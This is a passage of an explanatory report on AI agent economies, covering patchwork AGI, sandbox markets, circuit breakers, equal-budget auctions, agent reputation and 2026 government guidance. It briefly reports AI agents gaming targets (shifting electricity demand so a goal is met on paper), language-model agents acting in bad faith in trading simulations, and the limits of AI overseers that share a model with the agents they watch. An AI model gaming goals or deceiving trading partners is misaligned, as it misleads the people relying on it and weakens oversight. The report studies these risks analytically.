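Cheap agents can also raise the cost of using markets. When anyone can send hundreds of tailored job applications, employers have to spend more on sorting them. Shahidi and colleagues warn of this kind of congestion. They also warn that sellers may respond to better shopping agents by making their prices harder to compare.

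In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) give reasons why firms might grow. People can pass on only a little of what they know, and most would rather not work, so a large company spends heavily on communication and supervision. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and designers may be able to remove any tendency to shirk. An improvement to one agent can be copied to all the others. By the same logic, a company could copy a good AI manager as often as it liked, whereas in Coase's account the limited attention of human managers stops a firm from growing. Hadfield and Koh also cite a model in which falling organisational costs cause a sudden shift from many specialised firms to a few large ones that span many industries.

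The argument about supervision is weaker than the argument about copying. Hadfield and Koh themselves stress that nobody can be sure what goal a trained agent is pursuing, so a company may have to monitor its agents closely even if they never tire. In the sepsis experiment, coders without a safety lead left a dangerous program unrepaired, even though they were not lazy.

One drawback of copying an AI manager is that the copies' errors are correlated. Fifty branches run by copies of one AI manager may all order too much stock in the same week. Splitting the company into fifty independent firms would not help if they all rented the same model.

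## Proposals for economies and institutions of AI agents

In most of the experiments described so far, one company or research team chose the agents and wrote the rules. Nobody will be in that position if millions of people and firms send agents to deal with one another. Some researchers think these agents could together become more capable than any single AI system, and have proposed markets, identity schemes and safeguards to govern them.

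### General intelligence from limited agents

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a single AI system that can do any task people routinely do. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, suggest that it may instead appear first in a group of agents, none of which is generally intelligent. They call this a patchwork AGI, and their case for it rests on four premises:

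- AI skills are patchy. A model can reason at PhD level and then make a silly mistake on an easy task, so agents with different tools and strengths can fill each other's gaps.
- The strongest models cost too much for most tasks, which creates demand for cheaper specialists.
- Shared communication protocols let agents find and instruct one another.
- Connecting agents becomes cheap. If it stays expensive, the network will remain sparse and a patchwork AGI will take longer to emerge.

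In their example, a coordinator produces a financial report by asking one agent to find news and company filings, another to extract the figures and a third to analyse the trends. Kim and colleagues found that coordinated teams beat single agents at such work, but not in Minecraft, where each step depended on the last. A patchwork could give a task with dependent steps to one agent, but it would then be only as capable as that agent at that task.

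Cheaper general models would weaken the premise about cost. Tomašev and colleagues reply that specialists may still be slightly cheaper, but a slight saving may not cover the cost of handing work over. If a general model charges $4 for a four-step job and four specialists charge 90 cents each, the specialists save 40 cents but have to hand the work over three times. They are cheaper overall only if each handover costs less than about 13 cents. If a single model fills its own gaps first, AGI will arrive in one system after all.

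A patchwork AGI might go unnoticed at first, and it could emerge suddenly if someone released a better program for assigning tasks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that regularly solve problems, across many fields, that no member can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a great deal of information. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a proposal for agent institutions, takes the hypothesis seriously but concedes that its design could not detect such a cluster, because the design monitors only individual agents and pairs.

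### The argument from earlier societies

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay published in *Science* in March 2026, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas go further and call the idea of a single mind that improves itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong".

Part of their argument is that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social organisation, not from better brains. Primate intelligence grew with group size, language let people build on knowledge without rediscovering it, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand how the accounts served the wider economy, so in that sense the system was more intelligent than he was.

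Evans and colleagues also draw on their earlier work, which found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate between viewpoints, and that amplifying this debate makes them more accurate on hard problems. Models become more conversational in this way even when training rewards only correct answers. Evans and colleagues conclude that more powerful AI will come from richer societies of people and agents, in which an agent can copy itself, divide a problem among the copies and recombine the results.

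The findings about reasoning models weakly support that conclusion. A debate inside one model has all the facts in one place, whereas the groups on HiddenBench did badly because they had to pool facts held by different agents. Several viewpoints may well improve reasoning, but one model can apparently supply them.

The network scientist Petter Holme challenged the historical analogy the same month in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. Groups can also make their members collectively stupid, and Holme takes the diminishing returns in academic science as a sign that collective intelligence does not scale well. He suggests that perhaps a surplus of collective intelligence over collective stupidity produced the knowledge that AI learned from, but that the two now cancel out and neither people nor agents will get much further. He says nobody knows whether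 this is true, and would like researchers to find out before going ahead. He also suggests dropping analogies with human society, including his own, because commercial pressure may soon make agents quite unlike people. Holme distrusts promises from people with vested interests, and the *Science* essay lists a Google research team among the affiliations of all three of its authors.

DeepMind's proof in number theory is hard to reconcile with a limit that neither people nor agents can pass. Holme's doubt about the analogy has more support. Human groups draw on people who know different things, while copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Evans and colleagues partly anticipate this problem. They want designers to build in hierarchy, specialisation and structured disagreement, and they note that almost none of the research on human teams has influenced AI reasoning. But their claim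 is then more modest, because it depends on somebody designing the groups well.

### Planned from outside or grown from within

Cosmos Institute's *Faster Horses* also expects capable groups of agents. It follows Hayek in treating planning as something everyone does, which leaves open whether the planning should come from within the group or from outside. The essay favours growth from within because much of what people know is tacit, or hard to put into words. An AI worker placed in an office would therefore lack context, as a central planner does.

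The essay considers the objections that developers already train models to use context in human settings, and that companies may find it easier to fit an agent into an existing job, with its permissions and budget, than to redesign the work. It answers that real capability comes from relationships between individuals, which mostly restates the original claim. Tacit knowledge is also a problem for a market of agents, as Project Swap showed.

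Cosmos Institute accepts that crowds can fail, for instance when members leave the work to others or copy each other against their own judgement. It says the result often depends on the structures that constrain the crowd, and so concedes much of the case for outside planning. When nine agents had to share two servers, they did best after the researchers gave each one a different number and a rule for using it.

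But full control from outside also has limits. *Virtual Agent Economies* cites a traffic study by Geffner and colleagues (2025) in which planners who directly controlled most of the vehicles could not find a strategy that was both acceptable to each individual and able to withstand competition. A market combines the two approaches, since somebody sets the rules and traders make their own choices within them.

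### A sandbox economy

*Virtual Agent Economies* uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Such economies differ in whether somebody designed them and in how permeable they are, or how easily events inside them affect the human economy and vice versa.

| | Permeable | Impermeable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergent | Agents simply take part in the existing economy | Could arise if agents and people found it hard to do business |
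| Intentional | Designers allow trade with the outside under set rules | Researchers run experiments in isolation |

Tomašev and his co-authors think an economy of AI agents is emerging without being planned, and that it will be openly connected to the human economy. They fear that a crash among agents could spread to everybody else. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading contributed to a fall that briefly wiped about $1 trillion off US shares. A completely sealed agent economy would be useless, so they suggest partial barriers, such as a special currency for agents that people could exchange for ordinary money only under supervision. No company can create such a barrier alone if others let their agents trade freely.

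Researchers have run many isolated agent markets, including *Magentic Marketplace*. These experiments showed how agents behave inside a market but did not test whether a barrier would stop a crash from spreading.

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes two brakes modelled on those in financial markets. A circuit breaker would slow or pause trading during abnormal activity, and a tiny charge on each interaction would discourage agents from flooding a system with requests. In Anthropic's queue experiment, agents made about 20,500 requests for every job accepted. A charge of a tenth of a penny per request would hardly matter to an agent that asked once, but it would have cost those agents about £20.50 per accepted job. The charge could also discourage useful messages, and agents already share too few of their private facts. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that such charges have drawbacks, and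 they do not report testing either brake on AI agents.

Fraud among agents could also happen too fast for people to stop. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes three levels of oversight, in which AI overseers flag suspicious activity, a second automated system can freeze accounts, and human experts decide the hardest cases. Evans and colleagues similarly want governments to run AI auditors, such as one at a labour department that checks a company's hiring software for discrimination. But an AI overseer that runs on the same model as the agents it monitors may miss their mistakes.

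### Auctions with equal budgets

People with more money or better agents could take most of a shared resource, such as computing time. To prevent this, *Virtual Agent Economies* adapts an auction devised by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user receives the same amount of a special currency, and their agents bid for computing time, data or a place near the front of a queue. The result is fair by Dworkin's envy test if no user would rather have another's purchases and leftover currency than their own.

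If everyone has the same budget and faces the same prices, each user could have bought whatever any other user bought, so nobody who chose well will envy anyone else.

Even when budgets are equal, an auction can fail this test if some agents are weaker than others. Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 credits and want an hour on identical computers. Ana's agent gets the hour for 40 credits, while Ben's weaker agent pays 60. Ben would rather have Ana's result, which is the same hour with 60 credits left instead of 40. Charging everyone the same price would solve this problem, but it would not help a user whose agent bought the wrong thing.

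Budgets also stay equal only if people cannot buy extra credits with ordinary money. People who have no agent, or do not want to use one, have no say in the auction.

*Virtual Agent Economies* does not test this auction, but it cites a proof of concept by Elokda and colleagues (2024) in which auctions with a self-contained currency could work well if the agents considered the future consequences of giving way. The auctions in Economy of Minds and MarketBench did use language models, but to assign jobs to agents rather than to divide a resource fairly among users.

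### Paying agents to pursue public goals

Ordinary markets pay too little for work whose benefits go to everyone, such as preventing pollution. A mission economy would address this by rewarding agents for progress towards a goal people had chosen democratically. The idea comes from the economist Mariana Mazzucato's work on how governments can direct markets towards solving social problems.

*Virtual Agent Economies* also reports Kirchherr and colleagues' (2023) criticisms of such missions. For example, a government may favour particular industries or organisations, and progress on one goal may do harm elsewhere. AI agents add the risk of meeting a target without achieving its purpose. If a university paid agents to reduce its electricity use at six o'clock, they might just move the demand to five.

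Mission economies remain largely untested, and Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, found that nobody had yet deployed one at scale. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends supervised pilots with limited tasks, such as managing a campus energy grid, a city's delivery vehicles or the water supply of a farming district.

### Records for agents that can be copied

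People often deal honestly with strangers because they have a reputation to protect. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes giving each AI agent a lasting digital identifier so that it can build a reputation too. A marketplace could then issue a signed certificate stating, for example, that a seller's agent had completed its previous sales. A buyer's agent could verify the signature but would still have to decide whether to trust the marketplace.

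Such a record deters cheating only if the cheat cannot easily abandon it. Suppose a seller earns £10 from each honest sale and values each later sale at 90 per cent of the one before. Its future sales are worth £90 to it now. If cheating once brings an extra £60 but ends all future business, honesty is more profitable. But if the seller can start again at once under a new name for £5, cheating leaves it £55 better off.

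Tomašev and colleagues suggest a deposit that a dishonest agent would forfeit. In this example, the deposit would have to exceed £55, or £115 if buyers caught only half of all cheats. Honest newcomers would have to put down the same deposit, which could keep small traders out.

A person cannot easily become someone else. A firm can change its name and staff, but it usually has assets, a legal registration and customers that it would be costly to abandon. An agent's owner can do several things that make a record misleading:

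- **Copy it.** A thousand copies could trade on a reputation that one of them earned, and one bad copy could damage the rest.
- **Reset it.** An agent without its memory may not know what it promised or why others distrust it, so somebody else has to keep the record.
- **Replace it.** An owner could put a cheaper model behind a trusted name, and the record would then describe a different agent.

Reid and colleagues point out that dismissal and legal liability do not deter an agent as they would an employee. The penalty therefore has to fall on the owner. Tomašev and colleagues propose linking the identifier of every agent, including those created by other agents, to a verified legal owner. Because an agent's model or instructions can be replaced, the record would also need to show which ones it was using when it acted.

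Evans and colleagues give identity less weight. They expect agent institutions to work like a courtroom, which works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are clearly defined roles, whoever fills them. This reasoning is sound for limits on what an agent can do, since an agent that cannot spend more than £50 does not need a reputation for careful spending. But defining a role does not make its holder honest, and courts also rely on being able to discipline the people who fill their roles.

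Stopping Sybil attacks, in which one person creates many identities and has them vouch for each other, also requires linking agents to their owners. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 each. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes a proof of personhood, which would use an iris scan or vouching by people already verified to show that each account belongs to a different human. A rating system could then count endorsements by owner instead of by agent.

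Some forms of agent identification already work where a company knows its customers. Mastercard's Agent Pay, introduced in Australia in January 2026, lets cardholders authorise an agent to buy things and lets the shop and the banks see that an agent made the purchase. The open internet has no widely trusted body that issues identities to agents. Identities are also difficult to cancel without a central register, and identities that expire quickly are inconvenient for agents that run for a long time.

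Reputation has had some testing. Reid and colleagues cite simulations by Ren and colleagues (2026) in which language-model agents acted in bad faith when they traded and invested. Ren and colleagues proposed reputation as a remedy, but language models that combined agents' reports about each other gave praise too much weight relative to criticism. A good reputation system would have to correct this bias and resist Sybil attacks. As of August 2026, Reid and colleagues knew of no deployed system that did either.

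Agents may also need to prove a claim without revealing the private information behind it. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, could let a buyer's agent show that it has the £500 needed for a purchase without disclosing its full budget. This would protect buyers from sellers who charge whatever a customer can afford. It does not solve Hurwicz's problem of honest reporting, because it cannot prove how much the item is worth to the buyer.

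### Official advice and binding rules

On 10 August 2026, the Australian government published a report by Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute. It sorts groups of agents by how much authority their owners share, which determines who can prevent a failure.

| Setting | Example | Who can apply controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One organisation governs every agent | An internal IT help desk | That organisation |
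| Several organisations accept common rules | Pricing agents in an online marketplace | Each organisation and whoever runs the marketplace |
| No common authority | Personal agents on the open internet | Each organisation for its own agents, with collective action needed for the rest |

Agents need different safeguards within one organisation, between companies and on the open internet. Suppose a buyer's agent orders coffee from another company on a standard form, entering the date 03-07-2026 and the quantity 18. It means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads this as 18 crates on 3 July. A single organisation could correct its own form, but two companies have to agree on what each field means. They could also agree on a cooling-off period during which a person could cancel the order. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to treat every unknown agent on the open internet as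 potentially hostile.

Much of this advice is for future systems. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in 2026 rarely connected agents on purpose, except in programming. Their report lists possible controls without prescribing any, makes no policy recommendations, and does not commit the Australian government to act.

Singapore's guidance is also advisory, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January, and the May update added case studies on multi-agent systems and agents supplied by other companies, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

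On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly issued *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, guidance aimed at high-impact systems that support governments and critical infrastructure. Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* describes it as the first coordinated security guidance from several governments specifically on AI agents.

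None of these documents creates a new legal duty. Existing laws apply to the organisations that use agents, and a marketplace can bind its members by contract to rules on identity, testing or price fixing. Settling other questions would need new law. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests holding a coordinated group of agents accountable as a single entity, much as the law treats a corporation, and says that governments might ban transactions with unregistered agents. Reid and colleagues add that no single operator could stop a failure that spread across several platforms. They also say it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it shut down trading to contain such a failure.
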